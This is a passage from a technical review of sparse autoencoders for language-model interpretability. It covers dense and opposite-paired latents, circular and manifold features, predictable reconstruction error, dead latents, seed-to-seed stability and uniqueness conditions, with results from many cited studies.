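At the middle width, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction, much like the pet + cat latent. But k was four times higher at the largest width, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues used k = 128 throughout. They accept that too low a k may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with the hedging experiments, where too few active latents also produced mixed directions.

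The widest Gemini dictionary contained about 115,000 parent–child pairs, such as those linking food, potatoes and hash browns. Dorrell's condition concerns L1 dictionaries and strict nesting, so these pairs do not contradict it. They come from a TopK dictionary, and the selection rule accepted pairs in which the child fired without its parent on up to about 30% of the child's occurrences.

None of these tests used the hidden states of a chat model. An embedding summarizes a whole text, while a chat model's hidden state belongs to one token and helps to predict the next. Peng and colleagues leave residual streams to future work. Their theory predicts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have too few active latents, because the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio have similar directions and may all contain a San Francisco feature. Testing this would require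 training wide dictionaries at several higher values of L0 and checking whether those directions move apart. Finding matching latents in different dictionaries would not be enough, since two dictionaries trained with the same low k can learn the same composed latents.

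## Dense, curved and left-over structure

The calculations so far apply to features that are usually absent and have one direction. Language models also represent signals present on most tokens, such as a token's position in the text, and concepts that need two or more dimensions, such as the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder can only add up single directions with non-negative multipliers, so it splits these signals and concepts into pieces or leaves part of them out.

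### Dense latents and their opposites

Most dictionaries contain some dense latents, which fire on a tenth or more of all tokens. Among the densest latents in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs with almost exactly opposite decoder directions. The latent that fired less often seemed meaningless. They guessed that training had failed to find the best solution and that this latent cancelled errors from the other.

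In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, and in both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries.

One experiment tested whether training creates dense latents by itself. It removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the hidden states at layer 25, then trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not cause this drop. The dense latents therefore come from a particular part of the hidden states, but the test can't distinguish a dense signal from many sparse features that share the same few directions.

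### Why a dense signal gets two latents

Dorrell shows that the L1 loss favors opposite pairs for dense signals. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and λ is very small, so that the total activation on a token is again its distance from the bias b. Values above b need a latent that points up, and values below b need one that points down. For two example signals, the average activation is:

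| Signal | b = 0, one latent | b = 2, two latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on 60% of tokens; 1, 2, 3 and 4 on 10% each | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on 20% each | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The best b is therefore the median. If the signal is at its lowest value on more than half of tokens, the median is that lowest value, so nothing lies below b and one latent is enough. Otherwise, some values lie below the median, and the dictionary needs a second latent pointing in the opposite direction. Each latent in a pair fires on at most half of tokens, which is consistent with the usual range of 10–50% for dense latents. In the second row of the table, each fires on 40% of tokens.

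A third latent for unusually strong values would not help, because it would point the same way as an existing latent and need just as much activation. When Dorrell gave ten latents to one signal, only two stayed active. By the same reasoning, a rare signal also needs a pair of latents if its usual value lies in the middle of its range. An example is a property that is absent on 90% of tokens and can be positive or negative on the rest.

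The argument is weaker for the dictionaries in which Sun and colleagues found the pairs, because those use JumpReLU or TopK, which limit the number of active latents instead of their total activation. In the second row, a pair would fire on 80% of tokens, the same as a single latent. A pair does lower the number of active latents if most values cluster around the middle, because both latents can then stay off on typical tokens.

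TopK does not require the two directions to be opposite. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that when at least two latents can fire, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct a single signed direction perfectly. For example, two latents at 60 degrees on either side of the direction can each fire at strength a. Their sideways parts cancel, leaving strength a along the direction. An L1 penalty would rule this out because the pair uses twice the total activation of a single latent aligned with the direction.

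### Allowing negative activations

If activations can be negative, a single latent can cover both sides of b. *AbsTopK* (2025) does this by keeping the k activations with the largest absolute values. According to Dorrell, this kind of activation function eliminates the opposite pairs. *AbsTopK* reports better results than TopK and JumpReLU on a set of seven probing and steering tasks across four language models. It also describes a latent whose two signs represent contrasting concepts.

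*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) argues that opposite pairs halve a dictionary's capacity. The reduction seems much smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where only about 100 of the 16,384 latents at layer 25 are dense and pairing is strongest among those. Signed latents also have a drawback, because the training loss doesn't require a latent's two signs to have opposite meanings. One latent could therefore represent two unrelated features that happen to point in opposite directions.

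### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B by the signals they seem to follow:

| Signal | Where in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout | Strength correlates with distance from the last full stop, line break or start |
| Content words, such as nouns and verbs | First few layers | Word class predicts firing fairly well |
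| Current topic | Middle layers | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| First letter of the next token | Last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a letter |
| Certainty of the prediction | Last layers | Removing the signal changes how spread out the predictions are |
| Main direction of variation | Throughout | One pair closely matches it |

It makes sense for some of these to be dense. For example, a model always needs to represent its position in a sentence to predict when the sentence will end.

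The topic latents are unusual because their meaning seems to depend on the text. In one document, a pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. The team steered the model with each latent and used a second model to compare the generated text with examples for each latent. The comparison was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 71% when they came from other documents. This suggests that the pair marks which of a document's topics is active. However, the figures come from one of the most successful pairs, and a general property that is hard to name could produce a similar result.

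The certainty latents lie mostly along directions that contribute almost nothing directly to the final layer's scores for possible next tokens. They can still affect the output because the model divides the hidden state by the typical size of its entries before computing those scores. A large component along one of these directions increases the divisor and shrinks all the other components, which makes the predictions less certain. Removing one pair of these latents made the predictions more certain, but the effect was much smaller when the divisor was held fixed.

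These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Even a latent that fits one category well may combine several signals, because the sparsity penalty does little to separate signals that are present on nearly every token.

### Days of the week on a circle

In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can represent such a feature, since a circle needs a plane. A dictionary can still reconstruct it in more than one way. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1:

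| Latents | Average L0 | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Four, at right angles | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| Seven, one for each day | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every day exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Its codes don't show the circle, because Monday's code differs from Tuesday's just as much as from Thursday's. The order of the days can still be recovered from the decoder directions, where Monday's has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's.

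Latents tile a shape when they cover it by each responding to one region. Michaud and colleagues found that for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss could keep falling past 10,000 latents. When the points lay at varying distances from the centre, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension.

The encoder, rather than the loss, may cause this limit. A narrow tile would still give the shortest code at any distance from the centre, but the fixed thresholds of ReLU and JumpReLU let neighbouring directions activate a latent when the hidden state has a large norm. TopK avoids this, so it might continue tiling where ReLU and JumpReLU stop, but Michaud and colleagues tested only those two.

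Tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical decoder directions. They also looked for such latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few. Some dictionaries had 10–100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours were all dead.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways a dictionary can represent a curved feature, or manifold (a smooth shape such as a circle or a sphere). In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the shape and reconstructs every point on it. In shattering, nearly separate sets of latents cover different regions of the shape. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions fire together, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the shape.

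The study's artificial data combined 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. TopK dictionaries came closest to capture when k was about 4. A lower k split the shapes across unrelated latents, and a higher k led to dilution.

The researchers then trained five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 between 64 and 256, and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known shape, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that fired at ten-year intervals, following the last digit of the year, and others that carried information about the decade.

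These shapes affect what the model does. Moving a hidden state gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Steering with a single latent may instead push the hidden state off the curve, which could be one reason such steering often works poorly.

To study the whole shape, one must first find out which latents belong together. In a small test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature, comparing decoder directions identified the groups poorly. Statistics on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, separated them much better. Using these statistics on a whole dictionary revealed known shapes and a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups harder to separate.

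### Blocks of directions

The alternative is to give each feature several directions from the start. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of r directions. For each hidden state, the encoder computes a vector of r activations per block and keeps only the s blocks whose vectors have the largest norms. A block with two directions could represent all seven weekdays while counting as one active unit, and its two activations would give the day's position on the circle.

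Blocks need enough directions for the largest feature, but most features may need fewer. The loss therefore includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the singular values of each block's map from the hidden state to its part of the reconstruction. These values measure how strongly the map passes on each independent direction. The penalty pushes unneeded directions towards zero, so a block with five directions can act like one with two. The paper proves that a wide enough block can hold a whole feature and that, under its assumptions, the best solutions recover the feature's subspace. Small blocks also gave shorter descriptions of a vision model's hidden states, which supports this approach.

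### How predictable the error is

Researchers also call the residual, x − x̂, dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of it a linear function of the hidden state can predict. They fitted the function on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000, using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

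The linear function predicted 15–72% of the variance in the residual, and predicted less for dictionaries that were wider or had a higher L0. A separate linear function predicted 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the hidden state was only about 0.5, whereas shrinkage would make them point in the same direction.

Features missing from the dictionary could explain much of this. If a feature has no latent, its direction stays in the residual whenever the feature occurs, and a linear map can partly predict it from the hidden state. The residual's squared length can be predictable for the same reason. For example, a feature with no latent that is either inactive or at strength 2 adds 0 or 4 to the squared length, which is twice its strength in both cases.

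In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that the linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. The predictable part shrank, as one would expect if new latents were capturing features that smaller dictionaries had missed. Tokens that small dictionaries reconstructed badly also tended to be difficult for large ones.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the unpredictable part contains few features that a larger dictionary could learn. To test this, they trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one dictionary's error, which were about equal in size. The unpredictable part was slightly harder to reconstruct, with 59% of its variance unexplained compared with 54%, and its latents were slightly less interpretable, by about five percentage points. Both parts also damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their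 size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

Another possible source of the unpredictable part of the error is the sparsity limit. A JumpReLU latent leaves a weak activation in the residual but removes a strong one, and no linear function can reproduce that threshold. This would fit the finding that the unpredictable part shrinks when L0 rises. It would also explain why a better search for codes at the same L0 lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

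### How much error remains at greater widths

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 near 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve as

unexplained variance ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. It predicts 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.22 for about a million, and never less than 0.186. The floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues stress that it does not prove that every method must leave this much error.

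Gao and colleagues suggest that noise in the hidden states could explain a floor in the reconstruction error, and their control experiment supports this. Doubling the dictionary width lowered the error by only about 3% on random Gaussian vectors, compared with 16% on GPT-2 small's hidden states. If a model's hidden states included such noise, wider dictionaries would barely reduce the error it causes. If the dense part instead occupies only a few dimensions, a dense channel beside the sparse code could carry it, as Engels and colleagues suggest.

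One Anthropic study of an 18-layer model measured dark matter differently. It used a related method that reconstructs the outputs of MLP layers, with 10 million latents, and found that 39% of the weighted influence along the paths between units passed through error terms. This figure can't be compared with a share of unexplained variance.

### What an optimal dictionary may leave out

Dorrell derives a condition on the residual from the L1 loss, as a companion to the one that rules out nested latents. Let u be one of the main directions in which the residual varies, s the residual's strength along u minus its average, and σ² the variance of s. For every latent i, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

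(λ/2) × (smallest s) ≤ −σ² × (dᵢ · u) ≤ (λ/2) × (largest s)

where the smallest and largest values are taken over tokens on which latent i is off.

Suppose a "labrador" feature has no latent and occurs with strength 1 on 10% of tokens. Then s is 0.9 when it is present and −0.1 when it is absent, and σ² is 0.09. With λ = 0.4, compare two latents:

- **"Tuesday".** Labradors are sometimes present and sometimes absent when this latent is off, so the limits are −0.02 and 0.18. The condition holds unless dᵢ · u is above about 0.22. The labrador feature can therefore stay in the residual if it doesn't overlap much with "Tuesday".
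- **"Dog".** Labradors never occur when this latent is off, so both limits are −0.02. A latent perpendicular to u gives 0 and fails. The optimal "dog" latent has to take in some of the labrador direction, even if the model represents the two features along perpendicular directions.

A larger λ moves the limits further apart when a feature varies freely, so the dictionary can leave out more. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that is merely correlated with a latent's own feature can meet it and still pull the latent towards itself, as in hedging.

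Dorrell tested the condition on the 50 largest residual directions of L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 small. He divided the smallest λ at which each dictionary would pass by the λ used in training, so a ratio above 1 is a violation. The ratio was 0.19–0.35 on web text and Wikipedia in English, French and German, and 1.0–1.9 on computer code. On code, 4 latents were just over the limit in the 24,576-latent dictionary, and 18 were over it in the 768-latent one. All of these latents overlapped with a residual direction that separates indentation from fragments of variable names, which suggests that dictionaries trained on web text had missed structure that matters in code. A pass is much weaker evidence than a violation, because a dictionary can pass while omitting any number of features that vary freely, however important they are to the model.

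## Dead latents, random seeds and uniqueness

Many dictionaries can reach nearly the same loss, so the one an autoencoder learns depends on its starting values and the path the optimizer takes from them. Some paths leave part of the dictionary unused, and two runs with the same data and settings can produce different latents.

### Why dead latents stay dead

A latent affects the loss only through its activation. If the ReLU or TopK sets that activation to zero, a slight change in the latent's encoder or decoder direction doesn't change the reconstruction, so both gradients are zero. A latent that is off on every token therefore gets no update from the reconstruction error. It can become active again only if something else changes, such as the bias b or the activations of the latents that rank above it under TopK. Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of their latents this way when they used no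 countermeasures.

Many latents are dead before training begins. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used one TopK setup on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause was the average hidden state μ. With all constants starting at zero, a latent with encoder direction w has the reading

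w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The mean hidden state μ contributes the same amount to a latent's pre-activation on every token. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary by about 1. If a latent's encoder direction has −0.01 in that entry, the entry contributes −10, and the others vary too little to bring the total above zero, so the latent never fires. With +0.01, the entry contributes +10 and the latent fires on every token. Under TopK, the latents best aligned with μ take all k places, so many latents with positive pre-activations die too.

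Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, their formula predicts that almost no latents start with permanently negative readings at γ = 1, about 30% do at γ = 8, and nearly 50% do at very large γ. Competition under TopK can raise the dead share to 99% when 64 of 8,192 latents are active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two kinds of death.

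### Resampling, auxiliary losses and centring

In 2023, Anthropic used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new directions that point towards badly reconstructed inputs. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest readings to reconstruct the residual left by the active latents. They also initialized each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents for GPT-4 were dead.

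The auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead latents. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to medical search, it cut the share of dead latents in a dictionary of 9,216 from 29% to 0.4% with 64 active latents, and from 14% to 2% with 128. In *SynthSAEBench*, it works less well at low L0, where many latents counted as dead still fire, but only rarely. *SynthSAEBench* attributes this to training settling into a poor local minimum.

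A latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input is harder to fix, because the auxiliary loss also applies a ReLU and so gives it no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss mostly keeps latents from becoming negative in this way during training. Latents that start out negative can't recover until b moves towards μ. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

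Starting b at the average hidden state, or at the geometric median, removes the offset immediately. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents ended up dead with no remedy and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none with centring. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents also matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary four times as wide. Centring failed on the genome model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance and only latents aligned with them can become active. Rescaling the data to equalize the variance across directions fixed this problem.

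The number of dead latents is a poor guide to how many features a model has. Many latents die because of how they were initialized, and a better initialization can keep them active.

### One latent for two features

Training can also stall with a live latent pointing in the wrong direction. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur equally often but never together. The autoencoder has two latents and may use only one at a time. At the point where training stalls, with decoder directions rescaled to length 1, the first latent has encoder and decoder direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features. The second latent is dead, with an encoder of zeros.

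Either feature activates the first latent at 0.71, which gives the reconstruction (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each feature and 1 in total, although two correct latents would have no error. Yet every gradient is zero:

- **Encoder of the first latent.** The residuals are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Both are perpendicular to the latent's decoder direction, so a stronger or weaker activation would not help.
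- **Decoder of the first latent.** One residual pulls the direction towards the first feature and the other pulls it equally hard towards the second.
- **Second latent.** It never fires, so it gets no gradient.

Turning the first latent to (1, 0) would not lower the loss either, because it would reconstruct one feature perfectly and miss the other, for a total error of 1 again. Only moving the dead latent can lower it. If resampling points the dead latent at (0, 1), its reading of 1 on the second feature exceeds the first latent's 0.71, and the total error falls to 0.5. The first latent then fires only on the first feature and turns towards it.

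Tang and colleagues prove that similar points exist for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent gets two or more features. They call these points partial minima because changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Changing both together still might, so the theorem does not establish how often training gets stuck. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents, resampling after 5,000 of 30,000 steps led to a lower final loss. This fits their account, but a dictionary with more live latents should reconstruct better whether or not the account is right.

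They also found that an autoencoder can reach almost zero error without recovering any true feature. For example, suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents have directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first feature activates the first two latents at 0.71 each, which add up to (1, 0). The second feature activates the first and third at 0.71 each, which add up to (0, 1). The error is zero, but every latent is at least 45 degrees from both features.

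The sparsity rule would rule out this particular dictionary because it represents each feature with two active latents and a total activation of 1.41, whereas a correct dictionary uses one active latent and a total activation of 1. Tang and colleagues' analysis leaves out the L1 penalty. TopK, however, rules out the wrong dictionary only if k is 1, and nobody knows the equivalent value of k for a language model.

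### Two runs on the same data

A random seed sets the autoencoder's starting values. If training always led to the same dictionary, two seeds would produce the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

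By this rule, two 32,768-latent dictionaries for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two 131,072-latent dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and higher values of k lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. L1 and Gated autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run.

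A latent that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Latents shared by more seeds were easier to describe on average, but a single run evidently misses some describable ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up hidden states rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

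### Latents that recur and latents that do not

With many seeds, researchers can estimate how often each latent recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one dictionary, they checked which of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%. With training on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% still recurred in at most 5% of the runs.

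Removing the recurring latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing the rarely recurring ones. This was true even though the team removed four times as many of the rarely recurring latents to make up for their firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the recurring ones). The rarely recurring latents responded more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the recurring latents.

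The rarely recurring latents differ from run to run but occupy a similar region of the space. Their directions spread over the equivalent of about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with 80% for the recurring ones. The main directions of variation in one run's group also described the same group well in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides a shared subspace differently, as can happen when several latents represent a multidimensional feature.

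One experiment used artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable from run to run. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the subspace is much larger, at 60% of the dimensions.

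The choice of design also matters, as the same layer shows:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Recur in ≥95% of runs | Recur in ≤5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

The L1 penalty probably helps because it breaks ties between codes that reconstruct a hidden state equally well, while TopK does not distinguish between codes that each use k latents. The penalty also makes the reconstruction less accurate.

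However, runs can agree on a latent that is wrong. In the earlier experiments with known features, latents mixed features in a consistent way when L0 was too low and were wrong in no consistent pattern when it was too high. Seeds would therefore agree more when L0 was too low, although the latents are wrong in both cases. So the fall in stability as k rises is not a reason to choose a small k.

### Crowded neighbourhoods

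In November 2026, Lim, Dasari and colleagues asked in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* whether a single run can predict which latents will recur. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70m with three seeds at each of three sparsity levels, using 8,192 latents and one billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64.2% at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

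Dead latents explain only part of the collapse. At k = 256, 69% of latents were dead, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70m's hidden states have 512 dimensions, so this dictionary may use half as many latents per token as there are dimensions. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. Reconstruction would then do little to determine which directions the dictionary learns.

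The best single predictor of a latent's stability was crowding, its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. At k = 64, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. The same comparison gave only 61% for how often a latent fires, and 87% for six statistics together. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite effect of crowding, since a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the directions. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts that attract many latents in every run.

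The data mostly rule out the possibility that crowded latents matched only because many directions were nearby. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of almost zero. However, all the runs used the same data order, which probably made their dictionaries more alike.

### What counts as a match

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but a latent that mixes two features equally can still match a pure latent for either one, as in the comparisons across widths. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lowers the share of stable latents for every design but keeps the designs in the same order. Comparisons between designs at the same threshold are therefore more reliable than the percentages themselves.

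Requiring the encoder directions to match can change the result much more than requiring each latent to have its own partner. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, compared seeds on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% also met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which requires an encoder match too. An encoder direction may change when other parts of the dictionary do, because it depends on the feature's neighbours. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing, they got nearly the same set of matches.

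Even with similar matching rules, results for the same model can differ widely. At layer 3 of Pythia-70m, Jedryszek and Crook found decoder matches for fewer than 10% of latents in ordinary TopK dictionaries, compared with Lim and colleagues' 64%. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as wide, which may explain some of the difference. Training length may also matter. Among the latents in Lim and colleagues' runs that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at one billion.

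### Conditions for a unique answer

The classical theory of sparse coding starts with a known dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that a code with at most m active latents is unique if every set of up to 2m dictionary directions is linearly independent. If two different codes gave the same hidden state, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that cancel exactly, which the condition rules out. Three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, meet the condition for m = 1 but not for m = 2.

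If the dictionary also has to be learned, the conditions are stricter. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true dictionary is the only optimal solution when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Each hidden state then lies along a single feature direction. The proof also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, so the ReLU sets every other latent to zero and the code is exact.

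A language model's hidden states are far from meeting these assumptions. A space of d dimensions can hold at most 2d directions if no two have a positive dot product. For d = 4,096 that is 8,192 directions, while the largest dictionaries have millions of latents. Cui and colleagues' uniqueness result also requires exactly as many latents as features, and the same directions in the encoder and decoder. Their autoencoder can fail when features occur together. For example, if two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, it recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0.

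Nelson and colleagues allow many features at once. Their theorem says that two trained autoencoders have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents, under these conditions:

- Both reconstruct nearly every hidden state accurately.
- Latents that fire together have sufficiently distinct directions.
- Co-occurrence varies enough. Any two latents sometimes fire apart, and for each latent, some pairs of codes have only that latent in common.
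- Activations vary over a continuous range.

The second condition has a precise form. Take the latents active in either of two codes that occur in the data. For any multipliers z on those latents,

(1 − δ) × ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) × ‖z‖²

where Dz is the sum of the decoder directions with those multipliers. If the directions are perpendicular, δ is 0. For two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.6, it is 0.6. The condition prevents different codes from giving nearly the same reconstruction, much like the redundancy condition of Peng and colleagues, but it applies only to combinations that actually occur.

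A unique solution requires features to co-occur in varied ways. If two features always appeared together in the same proportion, the data would contain only their sum, and an autoencoder could divide that sum between two latents in any way.

Accurate reconstruction is the hardest condition to meet. If two encoders share a dictionary and each reconstructs a hidden state to within a distance e, their reconstructions are at most 2e apart, so their codes differ by at most 2e/√(1 − δ). In the earlier Claude 3 Sonnet estimate, hidden states had a length of 64 and a typical error of 38. With δ = 0.5, the limit is about 107, which is greater than the length of the hidden state, so the guarantee does not rule out completely different codes.

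### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if every training run learns the same dictionary, the codes can differ. The earlier hidden state (1.2, 1.6), for example, equals both 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1). If two latents may fire, one encoder can produce the first code and another the second. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. If someone explains a model's answer by listing the latents that fired, a second training run might therefore give a different list.

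They measured both kinds of stability on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40. They then tested three changes meant to make the answer more nearly unique. The first allows negative activations, as in *AbsTopK*. The second adds a penalty that pushes the directions of co-active latents apart, and the third replaces the one-pass encoder with five repeated steps. The last column converts their measure of overlap into a number of latents:

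| Version | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Shared active latents, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 31 |
| Plus penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 28 |
| Plus five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 22 |

Negative activations alone gave the most stable result. The full version had the lowest error but was slightly less stable than ordinary TopK. On artificial data with randomly chosen directions, the full version had been almost perfectly stable, with a dictionary similarity of 0.999 compared with 0.61 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues attribute the difference to optimization. Another possibility is that Pythia's hidden states, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of 40 fixed directions.

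### Training for stability

Other methods restrict the possible directions before training. Archetypal autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of data points. According to Nelson and colleagues, this made dictionaries more similar between runs. The original tests used vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with the method on text.

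Feature anchoring, a method from Tang and colleagues, ties some latents to directions that researchers already know. On artificial data, it raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. On CLIP image embeddings, recovery rose from 0% to 24%, but the targets were average embeddings of image classes, which may not be features that CLIP uses.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent fires by adjusting its encoder constant during training. They prove that a version of this method recovers all the features in data that fit their statistical model. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they report that the method gives more consistent latents than TopK and competitive reconstruction.

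Jedryszek and Crook add a small penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70m, the share of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, at k = 40 the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

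Gerasimov and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and combine several runs. They pool the latents, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that recur most often across runs, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. During this training, though, some latents moved towards directions that recur less often, so those directions seem to help reconstruction even though they are missing from most runs.

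## Where the meaning comes from

Some latents appear in only one training run and still have a clear description. The training objective contains no term for meaning, so any match between latents and concepts must come from the statistics of the hidden states or from the labels that people and language models add after training.

### What the loss depends on

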